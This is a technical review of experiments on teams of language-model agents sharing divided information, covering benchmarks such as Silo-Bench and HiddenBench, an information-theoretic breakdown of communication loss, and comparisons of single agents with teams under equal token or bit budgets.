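Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, used computing problems with exact answers. They divided the data equally among 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents and sorted 30 tasks into three levels by the communication that an efficient team of N agents would need:

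| Level | Example | Efficient exchange |
|---|---|---|
| I | Find the largest number | Each agent reports one result, so messages grow in proportion to N |
| II | Compute running totals | Neighbours pass results along a chain, in N − 1 exchanges |
| III | Sort the whole list | Any agent may need data from any other, so messages grow at a rate between N log N and N² |

The agents chose what to send and to whom, and each message arrived one round later. Every agent had to give the answer, and the success rate was the share of agents that got it exactly right. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 36.9 per cent, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9 per cent and Qwen3-Next 8.2 per cent. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 62 per cent at Level I to 12 per cent at Level III, where no team of 50 or more agents succeeded.

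Some of these problems are hard even for one agent with all the data, so Liu and colleagues also measured how much of the single agent's success a team loses. With GPT-OSS-120B, pairs lost between 15 and 49 per cent of that success, depending on the level, and teams of 50 lost between 80 and 100 per cent at Levels II and III. The total amount of data grew with the team, so the larger teams also faced larger problems.

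Liu and colleagues conclude that agents exchange enough information but fail to combine it. They found that agents communicated actively and in patterns that suited the task, and that many wrong answers earned partial credit. On Level I tasks, DeepSeek scored 88 per cent with partial credit and 62 per cent without it.

Partial credit is weak evidence that an agent had all the information, because an agent that never received a colleague's number may still come close to the right total. At Level III, teams of 50 or more agents scored between 8 and 16 per cent with partial credit but got nothing fully right. Credit at this level depends on the longest correctly ordered subsequence in the answer. In a randomly shuffled list of 500 numbers, the longest increasing subsequence contains about 40 numbers, or 8 per cent of the list. Scores this low therefore can't show whether the agents failed to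 combine the data or never had it.

### Why the three gaps differ

| | HiddenBench | TeamGym | Silo-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in a team | Mostly four | About 2 to 10 on average, depending on the material, plus a coordinator | 2 to 100 |
| What each agent holds | The common facts and a private share | One necessary fact, or source material containing it | An equal share of the data |
| What agents know about the split | Nothing | A public label gives each agent's subject | Each has only part of the data |
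| Common facts | Mislead | None in the main comparison | None |
| Whose answer counts | Each agent's, averaged | The coordinator's | Each agent's, averaged |

TeamGym's gap is less than half of HiddenBench's, partly because its labels give the coordinator some idea whom to ask and its neutral starting point means there is no wrong answer to overcome. Silo-Bench requires more computation, since its agents must do more than exchange data.

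### Whether stronger models lose less

Averaging Park and colleagues' results over the 12 collections, with equal weight for each, gives these success rates by model. Rounding makes some gaps differ by a point from the difference between the columns:

| Model | One model, all facts | Team, facts split | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94 | 78 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 47 | 34 |
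| Qwen3-235B | 76 | 49 | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73 | 44 | 29 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 | 38 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53 | 33 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49 | 27 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21 | 8 | 13 |

The weakest model has the smallest gap only because it has little success to lose. The share of success that survives the split is a better measure. GPT-5.5 keeps more than four fifths, the smallest Gemma keeps less than two fifths, and the other six models all keep between 56 and 64 per cent, despite large differences in how well they do alone. The strongest model clearly loses the smallest share, but the share kept does not rise steadily with how well the models do alone.

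GPT-5.5's own gap varies widely across the 12 collections. It is at most 7 points in seven of them, including zero for claims about company filings, but rises to 31 points for medical records, 41 for questions about code and 53 for code repair. Length may contribute to the gap in code repair, where each bundle of evidence averages about 3,600 tokens.

HiddenBench shows even less of a pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest gap, scoring 98 per cent with all the facts and 67 per cent as a team. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had a gap of 75 points, and GPT-5 models did little better in teams than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini.

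GPT-5.5 is the newest model in these three experiments. In *PerspectiveGap*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested some later models on a related skill, deciding which facts each team member needs before the team starts work. A model passed only if it gave every member all the facts for its role and nothing else. GPT-5.5 passed 62 per cent of the time, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol passed 36 per cent, and the average across 33 models was 17 per cent. The skill has therefore not improved with every new release. But the scoring also fails a model for handing out a harmless extra fact, so these results can't show whether newer teams have a smaller communication gap.

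## Where the loss arises: what is sent, what is chosen and what is used

A team of language models can do worse than a single model with the same facts for several reasons. The agents may use a kind of message that can't hold the necessary facts. A sender may leave out a necessary fact that would have fit. Or a reader may receive everything it needs and still draw the wrong conclusion. Chu and Shen, in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, call the corresponding requirements sufficiency, selection and utilization. They test each on small artificial tasks for which they can calculate the right probability exactly.

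They score predictions by *logarithmic loss*, in which an agent that gave probability p to what happened loses −ln p. A prediction of 50 per cent therefore loses ln 2 = 0.693 whatever happens, and a confident mistake loses far more. The loss is measured in *nats*. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so 0.693 nats is one bit.

Let H(Y | Z) be the average loss of the best possible predictor of an outcome Y who knows Z. A team's total shortfall, compared with a perfect predictor who has all the facts, is then the sum of three parts:

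| Part of the shortfall | Source of the loss |
|---|---|
| H(Y given the best possible messages) − H(Y given all the facts) | The format and its length limit |
| H(Y given the actual messages) − H(Y given the best possible messages) | The sender's choice |
| The team's loss − H(Y given the actual messages) | The reader's mistakes |

The "best possible messages" are the most informative ones that the format and length limit allow. None of the three parts can be negative, and extra bandwidth directly reduces only the first.

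### When the format loses the answer

Suppose a customer orders one of two types of connector and a warehouse ships one. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and the other knows which type the warehouse shipped. Both types are equally likely in each case. Each agent correctly puts the probability of a match at 50 per cent, whichever type it has seen. The agents therefore learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but they would know whether the connectors match if they told each other the types.

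Let U stand for all the private evidence, S for what everyone knows, and P* for the agents' exact probability reports. Chu and Shen define the reporting loss as

Δ_P = H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U) = I(Y; U | S, P*)

The last term is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much someone who already had the reports would still learn from the private evidence. For the connectors it is 0.693 − 0 = 0.693 nats, or one bit, which is all the information available.

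Probability reports are sometimes enough. In the tiger game, an agent's belief that the tiger is on the left is either 0.85 or 0.15 after one hearing, so the number reveals what it heard. Reports are also enough if the agents' private signals err independently, but combining them takes care. Suppose a machine is as likely to be faulty as not. An inspection that is right 75 per cent of the time finds a fault, and all three agents know this. Each agent also reads its own instrument, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and all three instruments read normal. Each agent then reports a 56 per cent chance of a fault, or odds of 9 to 7. Averaging leaves the figure at 56 per cent, but this counts the inspection too heavily. The correct rule multiplies the three odds and divides out the two extra copies of the inspection's odds of 3 to 1:

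(9/7)³ / 3² = 0.236

These odds equal a probability of 19 per cent. With this rule, the reports of two Qwen3.5 models (9 and 27 billion parameters) gave the exact answer in all 32 versions of the task.

The rule fails when facts matter only in combination. In a harder version of the connector task, which added capacity and temperature requirements, pooling probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while forwarding the specifications gave 60. Both Qwen models had reported their probabilities exactly, so the whole difference came from sending probabilities instead of specifications.

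To vary the size of the loss, Chu and Shen gave each of two agents a sensor reading and one digit of a two-digit binary code. Whether the digits match is a further clue about the state, but neither digit says anything alone. These are the results with sensors that are right 70 per cent of the time, in nats:

| How often the code clue is wrong | Reporting loss by the formula | Measured penalty, Qwen 27B | Measured penalty, Qwen 9B |
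|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| 30% | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.055 |
| 10% | 0.275 | 0.290 | 0.244 |
| 2% | 0.457 | 0.457 | 0.338 |
| 0% | 0.541 | 0.541 | 0.551 |

The last row is easy to check. A perfect code clue would remove all doubt, so the loss is whatever doubt remains after pooling the two sensors. They agree 58 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.432 nats, and disagree 42 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.693:

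0.58 × 0.432 + 0.42 × 0.693 = 0.541

Across all nine settings, the larger model's penalty stayed within 0.020 nats of the formula's value. Since the formula is a mathematical identity, this match mainly shows that the model made almost no mistakes of its own. The smaller model made more, and its column excludes the 19 invalid answers it gave across the nine settings. In three other settings, its measured penalty rose as the reporting loss fell.

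### Exchanging probabilities more than once

Agents can learn more from each other's probabilities over several rounds. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, analyse a puzzle with hidden signs, each +1 or −1. In the version with three signs, Alice knows b₁ and b₃, Bob knows b₂, and the probability that action 1 is correct is

½ + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃

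Suppose the signs are +1, −1 and +1. The terms that involve Bob's sign average out for Alice, so she reports 0.70. Bob infers that b₁ is +1, takes his own sign into account and reports 0.55. Alice infers b₂ from this and reports 0.45, which is the exact answer and makes action 0 the better choice. If they may only name the action they favour, both keep saying "1" and they choose wrongly. Naming actions leads to the wrong choice in a quarter of all cases.

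Each sign in this puzzle changes the probability once the earlier signs are known. Neither connector type changes it by itself, so agents who report only probabilities about the connectors will always report 50 per cent.

Language models gained little from simply stating probabilities. Shi and colleagues gave two agents complementary halves of a small maze and let them exchange messages before choosing each move. For three of the four models, stating probabilities did no better than naming a move. The researchers then trained a small network to correct the reports, so that a report of 70 per cent would be right about 70 per cent of the time. After four rounds of messages, the agents succeeded at least twice as often as with uncorrected reports.

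Part of this gain arose because the correct move in these mazes was down or right 97 per cent of the time. A crude rule replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right. It worked about as well as the network for GPT-5.4-nano and slightly less well for GPT-5.

### Choosing facts without knowing the question

A sender that can't forward everything has to guess what the receiver will need. The INDEX problem is a standard example from communication complexity, the study of how many bits people or machines must exchange to compute something together. Alice holds a table of K bits, and Bob has to give the value of one entry, but only he knows which entry he needs.

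If only Alice may speak and Bob must never be wrong, she has to send K bits. With K − 1 bits she would have half as many messages as there are tables, so two tables would share a message. If Bob needs an entry where those tables differ, he will give the same answer for both and be wrong about one.

Even if Bob is allowed occasional errors, the number of bits Alice needs still grows in proportion to K. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) proves this for INDEX by counting possible answers. Each message determines Bob's answer to every question he might have, so short messages allow only a few complete sets of answers. If Alice sends at most a tenth as many bits as a large table has entries, at least half of all tables differ from every available set in at least a quarter of their entries. Bob is then wrong at least one time in eight on random tables and questions.

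If Bob speaks first, he can name the entry in log₂ K bits, rounded up, and Alice can answer with one bit. For 1,024 entries, that takes 11 bits instead of the 1,024 needed to send the whole table. If communication were free, Bob would not need to ask, because Alice could send the whole table. With a narrow channel, the order in which the agents speak can matter as much as the channel's width.

Some questions need little communication even without a query. If w agents need to find out whether a list of N bits contains an odd number of ones, each can reduce its share of the list to a single bit. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) describes a way to combine these bits in a number of steps proportional to N/w + log w, although the total work still grows with N.

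Chu and Shen turned INDEX into a task about a maintenance manual. One agent holds a yes-or-no decision for each of 16 or 64 error codes, another knows which code has appeared, and a final reader decides. Messages may deliver 64 tokens in total. These are the correct answers out of 100:

| How the agents communicate | Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B |
|---|---|---|
| The question goes to the manual holder first | 100 | 100 |
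| A fixed rule sends as many entries as fit | 74 | 74 |
| The manual holder picks entries without the question | 66 | 69 |

The fixed rule delivered seven entries, which included the one that mattered in 29 of the 100 cases. In the other 71, the reader had to guess. A perfect reader of seven entries would lose about 0.50 nats on average, and Qwen 27B lost 0.484, so nearly all of its loss came from missing information. When the models picked the entries themselves, they sent fewer than would fit, with the smaller model averaging 2.8 and the larger 4.9. Their instructions had limited them to five.

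The advantage of asking first also depended on a wasteful format. The agents wrote each entry in full, as in "E017=1", so a 64-entry manual took 460 tokens to convey 64 bits. When a program instead wrote every four entries as one hexadecimal digit, the whole manual and the question took at most 33 tokens, and teams that sent everything at once also got every sampled case right.

Asking first helps only if the agent sends its question. Google's small Gemma-4-E4B failed to deliver the question in 32 of 50 exchanges, nearly always because it sent a correctly formatted but empty message. It got 35 cases right, compared with 37 under the fixed rule. The answer was correct in all 16 cases where both the question and the right entry reached the reader. Qwen 9B left out the question in one of 100 cases with a 64-token limit, four with 256 tokens and six with 1,024, so a higher limit did not make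 it more reliable.

Some omissions resulted from the experimenters' rules. In one version of the connector task, the agents took turns and divided the 64 tokens between them. The first speaker had 21 tokens and was advised to send at most two facts, although its three relevant facts would have fitted into 19 tokens. The two Qwen models made 10 and 7 errors in 60 cases, and every error came after an agent left out a necessary fact. When each sender had 32 tokens and was advised to send up to four facts, both models answered all 60 correctly.

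### Complete messages and wrong answers

Chu and Shen then lengthened the manual to 1,024 entries. With a 64-token limit, only part of the hexadecimal table arrived, and Qwen 27B answered 18 of 25 cases correctly. Raising the limit to 256 tokens let the whole table through, but the score rose only to 22.

More bandwidth could not have fixed the last three errors because no information was missing. The reader had to do work to use the table. To look up entry 700, for example, it had to find the 175th digit in an unbroken string and convert it into four binary digits. It could use up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning before it answered. With the same prompts and a limit of 32,768 tokens, it got all 25 cases right. Three cases are too few to measure how large this effect is, but the channel did not cause the errors, since the prompts were identical.

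Teams that asked first got all 25 right with the smaller reasoning allowance and only 28 delivered tokens. But this narrower channel needed more computation. The teams processed about 42,600 tokens across their three model calls, compared with about 5,100 for the reader of the hexadecimal table.

More reasoning does not fix every failure. Doubling Qwen 9B's reasoning allowance did not change its scores on the shorter manuals, either when the question came first or when the fixed rule chose the entries. When the agents took turns choosing facts to send, the number of missing questions rose from two to five in 50 cases.

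Logs from Silo-Bench, the set of computing problems with divided data, also help to separate missing information from misused information. Liu and colleagues classified about 300 runs, some of which had more than one kind of failure:

| What happened | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The team succeeded | 50.8% |
| An agent answered before hearing from enough others | 37.2% |
| The agents gave conflicting answers | 29.9% |
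| An agent had all the data but calculated wrongly | 28.6% |

The last row is better evidence that agents use data poorly than the partial scores that Liu and colleagues mostly rely on, because the logs record that the data arrived. In one run, an agent with all the data answered 619 when the correct total was 620. But the most common failure was stopping too early. One agent in a team of 100 answered after contacting only 28. It could have got the missing data by waiting or asking, so its mistake was judging that it knew enough.

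Long messages can also make the facts harder to use. When Shi and colleagues gave each agent its partner's full response instead of a few probabilities, the two models they tested solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85 per cent when it saw the whole maze.

### Rewarding useful messages

If agents choose and use facts badly, training might help. In the training described earlier, Park and colleagues scored only the team's final decision, which makes it hard to tell which message helped. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) score each message separately.

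They train on a simple game. A table rates four options on five attributes as −1, 0 or +1, and the option with the highest total is correct. Two to four agents each see part of the table and discuss it in ordinary language. A program tracks which ratings each agent knows and calculates the probability that each option is best. It then adds up the *team surprisal*:

Φ = −Σ log₂ P(correct option | what agent i knows)

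This is the logarithmic loss again, measured in bits and summed over the agents. A statement is scored by how much it lowers Φ. If one agent reveals a rating that raises the correct option's probability from ¼ to ½ for two listeners, each listener's surprisal falls from two bits to one, so the statement scores two bits. The program multiplies this score by 0.7, because each listener misses an ordinary message 30 per cent of the time, and then deducts 0.01 for reading time.

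The agents can't earn these rewards by guessing or repeating themselves. A rating earns a reward only if it is correct and comes from the speaker's own information or an earlier report, and repeating what everybody knows earns nothing. Asking a question earns the value of a truthful answer, up to two bits. Agents also answer privately, and the program checks whether they chose an option that their information supports and added up the ratings correctly.

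Chen and colleagues trained three small models in this way and tested them on seven other tasks. The first three rows here give scores before and after training, in per cent:

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench | 64.2 → 75.0 | 64.6 → 71.9 | 33.9 → 40.0 |
| Silo-Bench | 63.5 → 68.9 | 67.0 → 73.8 | 33.3 → 39.0 |
| SplitQA, questions that need facts from two agents | 57.5 → 60.0 | 57.5 → 57.9 | 20.0 → 28.2 |
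| Average gain over seven tasks, in points | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Average gain if only the final result earns a reward | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

All 21 scores rose, and scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following changed by less than one point. HiddenBench is less of a departure from the training game than the other tasks, though. In 45 per cent of the games, the common ratings favoured a wrong option, just as the common facts do in HiddenBench. (These HiddenBench scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, because here the team's answer is a majority vote and the agents reason at length before voting.)

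The trained agents also communicated differently. In one Silo-Bench problem, four agents had to count how often a word appeared in their combined lists. An untrained team answered 18, although the lists contained only 16 words in total. In the trained team, one agent also miscounted its own list, but it wrote out the words, so another agent noticed the mistake and the team reached the correct total of five. A correct count would have been enough on its own, but the other agent needed the full list to check it.

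Many failures remained after training. On HiddenBench, Qwen3-8B's agents disclosed 74 per cent of their private facts, up from 69 per cent, and Gemma's disclosed 15 per cent, up from 10. GPT-5-mini judged conversations from three of the tasks and found these failures:

| Failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a colleague's input | 26.3% | 22.8% |
| Going ahead without needed clarification | 36.4% | 32.0% |
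| Missing or incomplete checking | 51.3% | 45.9% |
| Withholding information | 18.5% | 18.7% |
| Repeating steps | 85.1% | 85.6% |

### Limits of the channel and habits of the agents

Training can't remove the loss in the connector example if the agents may send only their separate probabilities. It also can't make a message much shorter than the table reliably answer a question the sender doesn't know. Both limits apply to every possible agent, but only under these rules about who may say what. Agents that write freely can avoid the first by stating the types and the second by asking the question.

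The teams in HiddenBench and TeamGym could write freely, and their facts were mostly short. The length limit lowered performance in TeamGym when messages were as short as 32 tokens. But in HiddenBench, putting every agent's facts into its first message nearly closed the gap, so most of the loss there came from what the agents chose to say. Much of the 23-point communication gap that Park and colleagues measured probably has the same cause, since their agents usually had room for the facts they left out.

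It is harder to say how far training can reduce this loss. Gains of about four points show that agents can change these habits, but the models were small and the training lasted only about 15 hours. Chen and colleagues did not test an equally trained single agent with all the facts, so, as with TeamGym, the remaining gap is unknown. Their method also needs a program that calculates what each fact is worth. Such a program is easy to write for a table of 20 ratings, but nobody has one for a lawsuit or a software repair.

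## Experiments that give a team and a single agent the same budget

A team of language models usually generates more text than a single model, so a team that does better may do so only because it computed more. Some experiments remove this advantage by giving a team and a single agent the same budget, either of tokens for reasoning or of bits that can reach whoever makes the decision. In the token experiments, the single agent can see or look up everything the team can, unlike in the experiments that split the facts among agents.

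### The data-processing argument

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Suppose an agent has a context C, which contains the question, any documents and its own reasoning so far. From C it computes a message M and sends it to a second agent, which has to find the right answer Y. The *data-processing inequality*, a standard result in information theory, gives

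I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I(Y; C), the mutual information, measures how much the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. The message can't hold more information about the answer than the context does.

Tran and Kiela turn this into a statement about errors. Let P_e(X) be the lowest error rate possible for someone who sees only X. Then

P_e(C) ≤ P_e(M)

The proof is a one-step version of Pynadath and Tambe's simulation argument. An agent with the whole context can write the message itself, read it as the second agent would, and give the same answer. It would then make the same errors as the team, but it may do better if it also uses what the message left out.

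The inequality applies only when one agent already has the whole context, so it doesn't cover teams whose members hold different facts. Two agents with different documents, for example, can each send a message computed from a context the other has never seen, as the tiger agents do when they report what they heard.

The argument also assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of its context, however much computation that takes, and it doesn't include token budgets. In the experiments that follow, the agent that gives the team's final answer also sees the question. With unlimited computation, it could ignore the other agents and do as well as any single agent. The inequality therefore can't explain why one arrangement beats another in these experiments, which measure how well real models use a limited number of tokens.

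### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela used *multi-hop* questions, which require chaining several facts together, such as where the director of a certain film went to school. They took the questions from FRAMES and MuSiQue, using only the four-step ones from MuSiQue. The prompts they published contain a question but no documents, so the models seem to have answered from memory. They tested Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

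The budget limits *thinking tokens*, the text a model writes while reasoning, and leaves out prompts and final answers. A single agent may spend the whole budget itself, while a team divides it among its members. There were five kinds of team, each with a final agent that combined the results or picked an answer:

- **Sequential:** a planner splits the question into steps, and each agent does one step and passes its result on.
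- **Subtasks:** a planner splits the question into independent parts, which agents work on at the same time.
- **Roles:** two agents try to answer, a third collects facts and a fourth looks for pitfalls.
- **Debate:** two agents answer and then criticise each other's answers.
- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently.

These are the average accuracies over the four models and two collections, in per cent. The second column is for a single agent with extra instructions to consider several readings of the question first:

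| Thinking tokens | Single | Single, longer analysis | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
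| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The plain single agent has the highest average in every row from 500 tokens up, though its lead over the best team is only 0.3 points at 10,000 tokens. At 100 tokens, four of the five teams beat it. Tran and Kiela set this row aside because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning.

There is a further reason to distrust that row. Most of the teams' lead comes from the Gemini models, which treat a thinking budget as a guide rather than a strict limit. With a budget of 100, sequential teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro reported using about 300 thinking tokens, compared with 84 for the single agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash the reported counts were similar, but the team's visible thoughts were nearly four times as long. Averaging the two kinds of model separately shows how much this matters:

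| Models, at 100 tokens | Single | Sequential | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and DeepSeek, with a strict limit | 26.3 | 28.3 | 28.4 |
| Gemini | 31.8 | 44.5 | 45.6 |

Where the limit held, the teams led by about 2 points.

The large budgets were not equal in practice either, because they only set a maximum. With 10,000 tokens available on MuSiQue, a single Qwen agent used 1,462 and answered 27.1 per cent correctly. The debating team used about three times as many, 4,465, and got 24.4 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception to the general result. On the same questions and budget, its debating team scored 45.8 per cent, compared with 42.8 for the single agent and 43.6 for the single agent with the longer analysis. But the team's reported thinking tokens came to about 6,600, compared with 1,500 and 2,200 for the single agents. The margin of error is also unclear, because the confidence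 interval printed for the team's score does not contain the score.

Single agents and teams did not always fail on the same questions. At 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave these results on MuSiQue:

| Who answered correctly | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 265 |
| Only the single agent | 124 |
| Only the sequential team | 72 |
| Neither | 714 |

The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed, but more often it drifted away from the question. Always picking the better of the two answers would raise the score from the single agent's 33 per cent to 39, but producing both answers takes twice the budget.

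In a separate test without a limit on thinking, the difference nearly disappeared for the strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which scored 49.1 per cent alone and 48.9 per cent as a sequential team.

### When the single agent's reasoning is damaged

The data-processing inequality compares a message with the full context. It doesn't compare the message with a damaged version of the context, so a team could beat an agent that has lost track of part of what it knows. Tran and Kiela tested this by letting Qwen3-30B think for up to 1,000 tokens about each MuSiQue question, damaging the text of its thoughts, and then having it answer:

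| Damage to the thoughts | Single | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| 30 per cent of tokens replaced at random | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| 50 per cent replaced | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| 70 per cent replaced | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| 70 per cent of words masked | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| 50 per cent of words deleted | 21.6 | 21.9 |
| 70 per cent of words deleted | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6 | 23.3 |

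With half the words deleted, the team was 0.3 points ahead, but the single agent led again when 70 per cent were deleted. The team's larger leads came under heavy replacement and heavy masking, mainly because its score held up. Replacing 70 per cent of the tokens lowered the single agent's score by 6 points but the team's by only 0.4. This is probably because each member of a sequential team writes down a result after its damaged thinking and the next member receives that result intact, while the single agent has no such record.

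The experiment shows that teams can be more robust to corruption, but it is weak evidence about long contexts. An agent with too much to read is more likely to encounter irrelevant material than randomly replaced words, and irrelevant sentences hardly affected the single agent. The experiment also corrupted the model's own reasoning rather than documents it had to read.

### Tasks that need searching and acting

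*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on tasks that take many steps and require tools, such as web search or a command line. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a summary with the same title, Kim and Liu (2026) reported that, across the first 180 combinations of model, task and type of team, teams did much better than single agents on work that agents can do in parallel and did worse on work that they must do in sequence. The study later grew to 260 combinations.

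The teams differed in who could talk to whom. Independent agents never communicated, and a program simply joined their outputs together. In centralized teams, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In decentralized teams, all the members discussed the task with each other, and hybrid teams combined the last two arrangements. These are average success rates, in per cent:

| Task | Single | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
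|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8 | about 21 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Repairing software | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

On a sixth set, made up of command-line tasks, single agents scored 34.4, independent agents 35.0 and centralized teams 27.8. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks each, so small differences between those scores mean little.

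Kim and colleagues looked at records of individual runs to see why the results for finance and Minecraft differed so much. A question about a merger divides naturally into news, company filings and effects on operations. Three agents could each study one in depth, while a single agent went through the sources one by one and covered less. To build a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The recipe took one instant lookup and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

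#### Measuring the overhead

Kim and colleagues measure coordination overhead by the extra turns a team takes:

overhead = (team's turns − single agent's turns) / single agent's turns × 100%

| Type of team | Average turns | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 263% |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 285% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% |

They state that all systems had the same budget of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt. They also report that single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as centralized teams, although the two succeeded about equally often overall. This would mean that the centralized teams used about three times as many tokens, which contradicts the equal budget unless the two figures count different kinds of tokens.

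If the teams did use more, their losses in Minecraft are even stronger evidence against dividing that kind of work. But some of their gains in finance may then come from doing more research rather than from dividing it among agents, since single agents averaged only seven turns across the tasks.

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the results and found no reliable link between more overhead and less success. They also report that success levels off at about 0.39 messages per turn, which would mean that further communication adds little. But each type of team has a single figure for messages per turn, so the curve covers only three different values. It predicts a 33 per cent success rate for hybrid teams, but their actual rate was 45 per cent.

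#### The 45 per cent threshold

According to the same model, extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. This rule correctly predicted the effect of teamwork for 15 of 16 pairings of a language model with the software or command-line tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes it as a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

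That caution is justified because the threshold is a ratio of two weakly supported coefficients. The coefficient for the number of agents is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient for how the effect of extra agents changes with the single agent's success is only suggestive after correction for the number of tests. The best-supported coefficient shows that all systems do better on tasks where a single agent does well, which doesn't help decide whether to add agents. In office work, decentralized teams gained 3.5 points although single agents were already far above the threshold.

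### Equal budgets in bits

Language models choose their own words, so measuring exactly how much a message conveys is hard. Salahshour (2026), in *The Tower of Babel in artificial intelligence*, avoided this problem by using classifiers that could send only a few bits. In the basic experiment, one classifier sees the top half of a handwritten digit and another sees the bottom half. Each guesses the digit and sends a short message to a receiver, which never sees the image. The receiver has a table with one cell for each pair of messages, and it learns from labelled examples which digit to name for each cell.

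With two bits, a sender has four possible messages for ten digits, so each message has to stand for a group of digits. If both senders group the digits in the same way, the second message adds no new distinction and the receiver can tell apart only four groups. If their groupings cross, there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of messages, enough for all ten digits. A simple way to arrange this is to write the digits in rows of four:

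| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Row 3 | 8 | 9 | | |

One sender reports the row of its guess and the other reports the column of its own. If both guessed 6, the receiver gets "row 2, column 3" and names 6.

Salahshour compared codes designed separately, as if each sender were the receiver's only source, with codes designed together. In one pair, the separate codes could distinguish seven digits and the joint codes all ten, and accuracy rose from 63 to 88 per cent. The senders themselves were the same in both cases. More generally, if each of n senders has K messages and there are C classes, crossed groupings can name every class and identical ones can't when

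K < C ≤ Kⁿ

For two senders and ten digits, the smallest budget that meets this condition is two bits per sender. With three bits each, separately designed codes distinguish nine or ten digits by accident, and designing them together changes accuracy by at most 2 points.

#### Better codes, but not always a better team

A team with good codes can still waste its budget. Two senders with two bits each have 16 possible pairs of messages, and one sender with four bits also has 16 possible messages, which is enough to name any digit outright. Salahshour therefore also gave the whole budget to the stronger sender and silenced its partner. The results for three collections of digits were:

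| What the two senders see | Gain from joint codes, two bits each | Team against one sender with the whole budget |
|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom halves | 22.7 points | Ahead from four bits in total |
| Horizontal and vertical pen positions | 18.1 points | Behind with two bits each, 0.9 points ahead with three and one |
| Two sets of measurements from one image | 22.4 points | Behind with two bits each |

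For the last collection, a search for the best division of the bits silenced the weaker sender in seven cases out of eight.

The row-and-column rule, which needs no data, recovered 44 to 63 per cent of the gain from joint codes, so agreeing on who reports what accounts for about half of the improvement. A convention about doors similarly helps agents that have nothing left to report to each other.

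The team's advantage grows once a single sender has enough bits to report its best guess. More bits can't make that guess more accurate, but a team can use them to send information about the other half of the image. On halved digits from MNIST, a larger standard collection, a team with six bits in total made about half as many errors as the best single sender that Salahshour tested.

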